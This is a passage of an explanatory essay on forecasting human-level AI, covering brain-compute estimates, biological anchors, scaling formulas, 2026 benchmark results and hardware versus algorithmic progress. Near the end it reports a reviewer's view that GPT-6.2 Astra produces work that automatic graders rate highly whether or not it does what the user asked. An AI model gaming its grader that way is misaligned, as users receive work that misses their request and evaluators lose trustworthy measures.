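Simulating the brain in more detail raises the figure again. In 2005 the Blue Brain project planned to model 10,000 neurons, including the electrical channels in their membranes, on a computer running at 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in this detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, though his own count of 10^11 neurons implies ten times as many. Nobody knew how much of this detail mattered for thinking, and Bostrom expected that a program could leave most of it out.

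To estimate when computers would reach these speeds, he started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching S operations a second from there takes log2(S / (1.5 × 10^12)) doublings.

| Target speed | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
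| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom expected computers to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024, so his later dates fit the unrounded product. A thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power is only ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years. Forecasters who trusted the hardware trend could therefore be very unsure about the brain and still expect fast enough computers within a few decades.

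### When computers reached the estimates

The forecasts for supercomputers came true. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and passed 10^13 operations a second, Moravec's estimate from the 1980s. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, more than twice his 1998 estimate. The fastest computers had doubled in speed about every 13 months since 1997. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, was running at around 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above Bostrom's high estimate as well.

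Strong AI did not arrive with Blue Gene/L. This is strong evidence against the view that intelligence would follow as soon as the fastest computer matched a brain. Bostrom and Moravec had not quite claimed this in 1998, since both allowed for a delay before AI researchers could use machines that fast.

Kurzweil had a different defence, that software was taking longer than hardware. He had made this point in 2001, before the hardware arrived, and gave software a whole chapter of his 2005 book. But here he concedes much of what McCarthy had argued, because if the hardware is ready before the software, computer speed is no longer the main obstacle. Moravec had disagreed on this point, and Carlsmith quotes him as saying that "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

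Yudkowsky argued that if enough computing power made it easy to find the right program, supercomputers should have matched the vision and agility of spiders long before they approached the speed of a human brain. By Moravec's conversion, a housefly is equivalent to 100 MIPS, about the speed of a personal computer in 1997. Programs of that time could follow a road, but they could not do everything a fly does.

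Moravec's own forecast was about cheap machines, so it can be checked against recent prices. According to Carlsmith, an Nvidia V100 chip, which ran at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, cost about $10,000 in 2020. In January 2025, Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its list price was $1,999, though many shops charged more. In 2025, $1,999 was worth about as much as $1,000 in 1997. The price excludes the rest of the computer, but Moravec's forecast for speed was very good.

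The same card falls far short on memory. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. Moravec had expected memory to keep pace with speed, but makers of graphics chips increased speed much faster than memory.

Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations a second in 2023, about 200 times the speed of the RTX 5090. The card is much faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use, but still slower than the forecast.

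### From running a brain to training one

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. These estimates assume the right software. A cleverly designed machine might need much less computing power, since it would not have to work as a brain does.

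Physics offers a way to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than this. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would require more computing power than this kind of limit, but he did not consider the argument conclusive.

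He warned that one cannot tell from his figures which actual computers could match a brain. A processor is idle while it waits for data, so memory and the speed of moving data also matter. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses in a large brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

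Carlsmith's most important qualification is that training a program takes far more computing than running it, and by 2020 researchers got their best software by training it. The image-recognition program ResNet-152 used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but had taken about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Moravec had foreseen something similar, imagining large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside robots, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot.

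Training programs changes the dispute over hardware and software, because researchers can use computing power to make up for some of the software understanding they lack, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Moravec and Bostrom estimated only how much computing it takes to run a program. A forecaster can now try to estimate how much it takes to find one through training.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs slightly from strong AI, because a machine could have that effect without matching people at everything.

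Her starting points, which she called biological anchors, were guesses about how much computing went into producing a human mind. The research group Epoch AI counts six. The "lifetime anchor" is the computing a human brain does while it grows to maturity. The "evolution anchor" is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom's figures for rerunning evolution would put that total at about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. Three anchors estimate the computing needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and they differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. The last is a guess at how large a network must be, based on the size of the human genome.

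Cotra gave each anchor a weight and estimated how fast the amount of training that companies could afford would grow. She expected computing to get cheaper, companies to spend more, and better methods to reduce the amount of computing required. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

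Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. In his view, the date of strong AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be forecast by extending a graph. As knowledge grows, the computing required falls, and strong AI becomes possible once the rising amount available reaches that requirement. He argued that biological estimates give only the amount needed for evolution's design, which engineers will not use.

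Yudkowsky compared Cotra's reasoning to predicting that strong AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses. That prediction would be obviously unsound because brains and computers use energy in very different ways, and he argued that they use computation just as differently.

The comparison is a good argument against using the brain to predict a date, but it goes too far if it means that the brain's computing power is irrelevant. A computer with enough speed and memory can imitate another machine's calculations, so an estimate of what the brain computes can show that a certain speed would be enough for the right program. Having 20 watts available does not show that. Someone still has to find the program, and Yudkowsky's objection holds for that part of the problem.

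Yudkowsky also doubted Cotra's assumption that better methods simply reduce the computing power needed for a result, halving it every two or three years. He calculated that, if so, researchers with the methods of 2006 could have reproduced any AI result of 2021 by using about fifty times the computing power. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

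In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), a founder of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misdescribed the report. Karnofsky read it as setting bounds on the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it, and he denied that the report assumed existing methods would produce such AI. On this reading, the report estimates when a known but expensive method would become affordable, and discovering a cheaper one would only bring the date forward. That weakens the objection about unknown future methods. But the estimate is a bound only if the expensive method would work, and no comparison with brains can establish that.

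In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and computing prices were fairly close, but that she had greatly underestimated how quickly methods would improve. By her own account, she had spent the least time on that part of her model. Together, the trends she assumed multiplied the effective amount of training by 3.6 a year, while later measurements found a factor of 10.7. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at her rate and 12 at the measured one. Alexander reports that putting the newer figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, moves its date for strong AI to 2030.

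Alexander judged that the kind of fundamental change Yudkowsky expected had not occurred by 2026, although Yudkowsky had been right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's. This verdict may be premature, because it is generally agreed that strong AI has not arrived, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey still put it at 2050, close to Cotra's original date. Alexander can show that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but how much training strong AI needs remains a guess.

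### Thirty years of a brain compared with GPT-4

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real AI models. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, a brain performs

10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 s ≈ 10^24 FLOP

in that time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth as much. Epoch's estimates are 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

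| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of brain activity (FLOP) | GPT-4's training as a multiple | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Grok 4's training used more computation than a brain performs in thirty years, even at the top of the range that Carlsmith found plausible. Yet Grok 4 did not have human-level general ability. Unless the brain computes much faster than Carlsmith thought, thirty years' worth of its computation is not enough to produce such ability with the methods xAI used.

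There are several possible reasons. The learning methods may get less out of each operation than a brain does. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and a lifetime total leaves out the computation that took. Some of GPT-4's training went into knowledge no person has, since the model learned from far more text than anyone could read in thirty years. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show how much more training would be enough, or whether more of the same kind ever would be.

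By Moravec's estimate, Blue Gene/L was fast enough to run a human mind in 2005. But at 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, it would have needed about 2,400 years to do the computation used to train GPT-4. If strong AI has to learn on anything like this scale, the computers of 2005 were far too slow to create it. Researchers at the time also lacked the network design behind GPT-4, the transformer, which dates from 2017.

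## How training replaced hand-written programs

To build GPT-4, OpenAI's engineers chose a network design and a large body of text, and a program then adjusted the network until it predicted the text well. Nobody wrote out the rules GPT-4 uses to answer a question.

### How a network learns from its errors

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, into another, such as the probabilities that the picture shows a cat, a dog or a ship. It does this in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training repeats four steps:

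1. Run the network on an example.
2. Measure the error, which is how far the output is from the right answer.
3. Calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly.
4. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Backpropagation does the third step by starting from the error and working back through the layers. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by a weight w1 to get h, then multiplies h by a weight w2 to get its output y. With x = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5 and the error is the squared difference, the error is 1.

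Near y = 6, the error rises by 2(6 − 5) = 2 for each unit that y rises. Since y rises by h = 2 for each unit of w2, the error rises by 2 × 2 = 4 for each unit of w2. By the same reasoning, it rises by 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 for each unit of w1. The program subtracts a small fraction of each figure, say a hundredth, from the corresponding weight. That makes w2 = 2.96 and w1 = 1.94, so the output falls to 5.74 and the error to 0.55.

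Both calculations used the same first factor of 2. Backpropagation reuses such intermediate results, so it needs only about twice as much computing as running the network once, however many weights there are. In a network with 60 million weights, testing them one at a time would take 60 million runs per step.

None of these steps is specific to cats or grammar. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 if p was 50% and 4.6 if p was 1%.

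### An old method on new machines

Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and by 1989 researchers at Bell Labs had used it to train a network to read handwritten digits. But in 1997 Bostrom did not expect backpropagation to lead to human-level AI. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. The method also needed a correct answer for every output, and he did not see who would supply those outside a few specialised tasks.

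The result that changed most researchers' minds came fifteen years later. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the network now called AlexNet, which had 650,000 units and 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. On new photographs, the right label was missing from its five best guesses 17.0% of the time. (The abstract on the conference's website gives 18.9%.) A version of the network won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

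AlexNet was a convolutional network, like the one that had recognized digits in 1989. Its early layers apply the same weights to every small patch of the picture, so whatever they learn about an edge in one corner works everywhere else. AlexNet differed from the earlier network in scale. Krizhevsky trained it in under a week on two graphics chips made for video games. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that researchers had released in 2009 after paying people online to label pictures.

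Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 5 × 10^17 operations. A 1997 personal computer, running at 100 MIPS, would have needed more than 150 years. That year's fastest supercomputer could in principle have done it in four days, but nobody would have lent it to a student for the many failed attempts before a success. This supports Moravec's argument that cheap computing lets researchers learn by experiment.

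Data and better methods contributed as well as hardware. In 1997 there was no collection of labelled pictures comparable to the one Krizhevsky and his colleagues used. They also used improved methods, such as switching off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, which discouraged the network from memorising its examples.

Bostrom's objection about correct answers applies much less to language models. They learn to predict the next token, and any text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it.

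### A formula for the error

Researchers can now predict how much a larger network or more data will reduce the error. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average error in predicting the next token of new text.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
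- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what people will write.
- A and a determine how much error a limited network adds, and how quickly that falls as N grows.
- B and b do the same for limited data.

Their published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They used their findings to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of data. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

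L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28
≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16
≈ 1.94.

An error of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14%.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Chinchilla needed about 6 × 10^23 operations. DeepMind had already used nearly as many to train Gopher, which had four times the weights and about a fifth of the data. The loss formula gives 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla beat it on most tests. Gopher's engineers had plenty of computing power, but they did not yet know how best to divide it between network size and data.

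The formula also shows how much computing it takes to make progress by scale alone. Making both N and D ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computing and lowers L from 1.94 to 1.81, which halves the part of the error above E. Bostrom was therefore right that the computing needed for training rises steeply with size, but he did not foresee that better chips and bigger budgets would meet that need.

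The constants are estimates. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted part of the same data in 2024, they put E at about 1.82. A more serious limit is that L measures only how well a model predicts text. The formula does not show whether a fall in L from 1.94 to 1.81 will let a model prove theorems or plan an experiment. OpenAI has nevertheless suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is e^L (about 7 in the Chinchilla example), and has published figures for its own models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* (2026).

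### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, thought the success of such methods fitted a much older pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that seventy years of research had shown general methods that use computing power to be the most effective "by a large margin". In his view, researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge into programs. This helps for a while, but then much more computing power becomes available and a simpler method outperforms those programs.

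Sutton named search and learning as two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. In chess, search beat programs based on human knowledge of the game. In computer vision, researchers had written rules for finding edges and other features that they thought people used. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* recounts that convolutional networks, which assume much less about how vision works, did better. Sutton wanted researchers to build programs that could make discoveries, instead of writing in what people had already discovered.

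This position is stronger than Moravec's in 1976. He thought most AI problems had known brute-force solutions, and McCarthy could reply that nobody had one for vision. Learning provided a way to use brute force to find a solution.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this from data would need far more computation. In his view, researchers were now using their ingenuity to design networks instead of to write rules.

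The training data contain human knowledge too, since people labelled the photographs and wrote the text. You On AI's *The Bitter Lesson* describes a related objection, that large systems absorbed human knowledge rather than defeating it. People also choose the training goal. A network trained to predict text will learn different things from one trained to win games, even with the same computing power.

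Later evidence favours Sutton on network design. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a transformer on pictures, leaving out most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million pictures. With enough data, the network could learn what Brooks thought people had to build in.

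The objections about data and goals are harder to answer, because more computing power does not by itself produce data that nobody has recorded or a way to score work that nobody knows how to judge. The economist Brad DeLong raised the same issue when he reprinted Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025). He asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's lesson to hold, and what people should do about the others.

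### Knowing how to train is not knowing how it works

People who can train a network may have little idea how the trained network works. The training program can be short, but it produces billions of weights with no labels or comments.

Finding out how a trained network works takes a lot of effort, even when the network is very small. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 50 + 80 makes 17. By examining its weights and activity, the researchers discovered that it treated numbers as angles around a circle and combined them with trigonometric formulas. The network had learned this method during training, without anyone programming trigonometry into it.

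Nobody can give a comparably complete account of a large language model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that without a clearer idea of "what's under the hood" he was less confident about what the model could and could not do.

McCarthy said that old computers were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Researchers got around part of this problem by learning to train models instead of writing programs by hand. But without a theory of what training produces, they cannot calculate which abilities the next model will have, so they have to build it and test it.

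### What the systems of 2026 can do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games made by the non-profit ARC Prize. A player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, no leading AI model scored above 1%.

GPT-6 Astra's score in September depended on its harness, the software that connects a model to a task and decides what it can remember. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's models let users set how much reasoning they do, and ARC Prize tried several settings:

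| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Constantin (2026) treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score may be the better guide to what the model can do, because a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The model itself had also clearly improved. In July, ARC Prize had measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's Standard score.

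OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) how much memory matters. The company was puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve long-standing problems in mathematics yet did badly at these games. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer model scored 100%. If that score came from the Provider Adapter, the improvement was a tenth of a percentage point.

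Mathematics has seen a similar jump. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI claims 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch corrected many faulty problems in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but such errors cannot explain most of a rise that large.

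### Work that is hard to score

In November 2026, METR released a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks alongside Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.6 months.

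These figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Its researchers found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole.

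The November tests included two tasks that called for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects these results to how companies train their models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. That works well when a computer can check an answer immediately, but it may take years to find out whether a research topic was a good choice.

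Measurements inside OpenAI show a large gap between AI's performance on tests and in daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tests, models reach a similar success rate on tasks more than ten times as long. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

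In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate AI, and that the gap is widening. He is right about the current level. His argument about growth is weaker, because OpenAI's success rate had doubled since March on two-to-four-hour tasks and had risen from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

AI may already be speeding up its own development. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved at certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that researchers estimate AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of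 the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, and that much of this evidence could support several interpretations.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is strong AI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and announced that "AGI has arrived", a belief that both men's companies profit from.

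*¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, published by Diario TI, reports that the research firm Forrester classed GPT-6 Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Forrester's analysts conceded, however, that it learned only within a session and collaborated unreliably. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet establish that the model was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It says a perfect score on its own test would not prove that ability, because the test's games are small closed worlds with fixed rules.

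OpenAI's own definition concerns economically valuable work, but EconoTimes (2026) noted in October that the company had published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its main test of such work. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a new internal version of the test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This gain does not show how either model compares with people. On another test, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, which is less consistent than an employer would expect an experienced analyst to be.

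Users of GPT-6.2 Astra noticed the same unevenness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz found that it solved extremely hard problems but often failed to understand what the user wanted. He also thought it was very good at producing work that an automatic grader would rate highly, whether or not the work did what the user had asked.

If strong AI means general ability at human level, these systems do not yet have it. They exceed most people at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but fall short where success depends on judgment, reliability or remembering what they learned a month earlier. Faster chips would help with some of this by allowing longer training, but trainers would still not know how to score a research idea when it is first proposed.

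## How much progress came from hardware and how much from better methods

Models like GPT-6 Astra depend on far more computing power than earlier ones and on better methods of using it. If nearly all the progress came from computing power, people could forecast strong AI by extending a hardware trend, but if much of it came from new methods, a forecast must also assume that people will keep finding them.

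### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two contributions in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Physical compute is the number of operations a training run performs. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which newer methods reduce the compute needed for the same result. If a new method needs a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method.

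Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency by a factor of a, the hardware share of the growth is

ln g / (ln g + ln a).

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. If efficiency grows 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year, and hardware accounts for ln 5/ln 15, or about 59%, of that growth on a log scale. If efficiency grows 6× a year, the hardware share falls to ln 5/ln 30, or about 47%.

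In this split, "hardware" includes bigger budgets and longer training runs as well as better chips, and "efficiency" includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

### Six fields of computing and the chess experiments

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers the period before language models became important. It examines logic puzzles, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Grace took the total improvement in each field and subtracted what faster computers had probably contributed. She concluded that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which means hardware accounted for about half to two thirds of the progress.

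Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, perhaps half of it from hardware. Some planning algorithms had roughly doubled in speed every year on the same machines. For factoring, Grace could not separate the effects of hardware and software. She also warned that her sample probably overstated software progress, because people tend to report on fields that improve quickly and keep records of whatever is easy to measure.

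Thompson and colleagues attributed more of the progress to hardware, finding that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. But computers and programs improved during the same years, so researchers cannot fully separate their effects using historical records. They can do so experimentally by running programs from one period on machines from another.

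In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered $1,000 to $10,000 for such an experiment. One attempt, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, matched an old program, Rebel 6, against a recent version of Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel, whose series had won a world computer championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 games. This showed that better software mattered a great deal, but not how much, because nobody can calculate a rating difference when one side loses every game.

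The experimenter then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, processors costing less than about $1,000 became eight times as fast at running the program. Hardware therefore contributed three doublings in effective compute (2^3 = 8) and software contributed five (2^5 = 32), so hardware's share was three-eighths, or 37.5%.

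The experimenter estimated that hardware accounted for 30% to 50% of the gain. Giving the old version eight times as much computing raised its rating by 189 points, half of the 379 points that separated the versions on one rating list. But if that list compared the versions on equal hardware, the 379 points are the software gain alone, and the hardware share is 189/(189 + 379), or 33%. This is close to the figure from counting doublings.

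The reverse experiment, running Stockfish on old machines, suggests that chess software lagged about ten years behind what the hardware allowed. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* found that ordinary programs on personal computers reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, although Stockfish could have done so on a 1997 computer.

The value of extra speed also depended heavily on how much the program already had. When Stockfish could examine about 17 million positions per move, halving that number lowered its rating by only 14 points. Cutting it from 8,500 to 4,300 lowered its rating by 335 points. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrank on very slow machines. Chess programs based on neural networks lost even more strength than Stockfish on slow hardware. Because a method can be excellent on one machine and mediocre on another,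 it is hard to give a single figure for how much it improved on older methods.

### Estimates for language models

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They collected 103 transformers and 127 models of other designs, and fitted a formula that predicted each model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the date. They found that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew nearly 3× a year, or about 22,000× over the whole period.

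Using the same formula, they estimated that replacing older network designs with the transformer was worth about a sevenfold increase in computing. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of the total 20,000-fold gain (ln 7/ln 20,000).

This result is now mainly of historical interest. It covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. The formula also treated every laboratory's methods as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

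Long-run comparisons of more recent models face another difficulty, because new models soon score near 100% on old tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's ability and D is the difficulty of the test. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply it rises. A model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Many models took several of the same tests, so the 1,324 scores in the data can be used to compare even models that had no test in common.

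To find the contribution of better methods, they related ability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

The number k measures how much ability additional computing buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Meta had released three families of Llama models, each consisting of models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Differences within a family therefore showed the effect of computing alone, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much ability from computing alone, someone would have to multiply F by

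e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6,

so efficiency grew about 6× a year. The ability of leading models rose by 0.55 a year in total, so methods and data contributed just over half.

Three families with four models each are a weak basis for k. The Llama 2 models gave an efficiency gain of 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models gave 20×, and the uncertainty range was 1× to 50×. At 1×, hardware explains all the growth, and at 50× it explains 29%. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models that used the best methods of their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×.

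The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave an even higher estimate. For each level of ability, it identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them to see how fast the required compute fell. The median line gave 16× a year. An average weighted by the author's confidence in each line gave 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×.

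This method can give absurd results when the models on a line are close together in time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, it would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. MIRI used many models to reduce such noise, and overall it expected efficiency to grow 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

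Catching up should also be faster than advancing the frontier. A company that can copy a competitor's methods, or train on the output of a stronger model, can reach an existing level of ability cheaply, but that doesn't mean anyone could reach a new level at the same cost.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Hardware share if training compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | 1× | 100% |
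| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 47% |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9× | 42% |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 37% |
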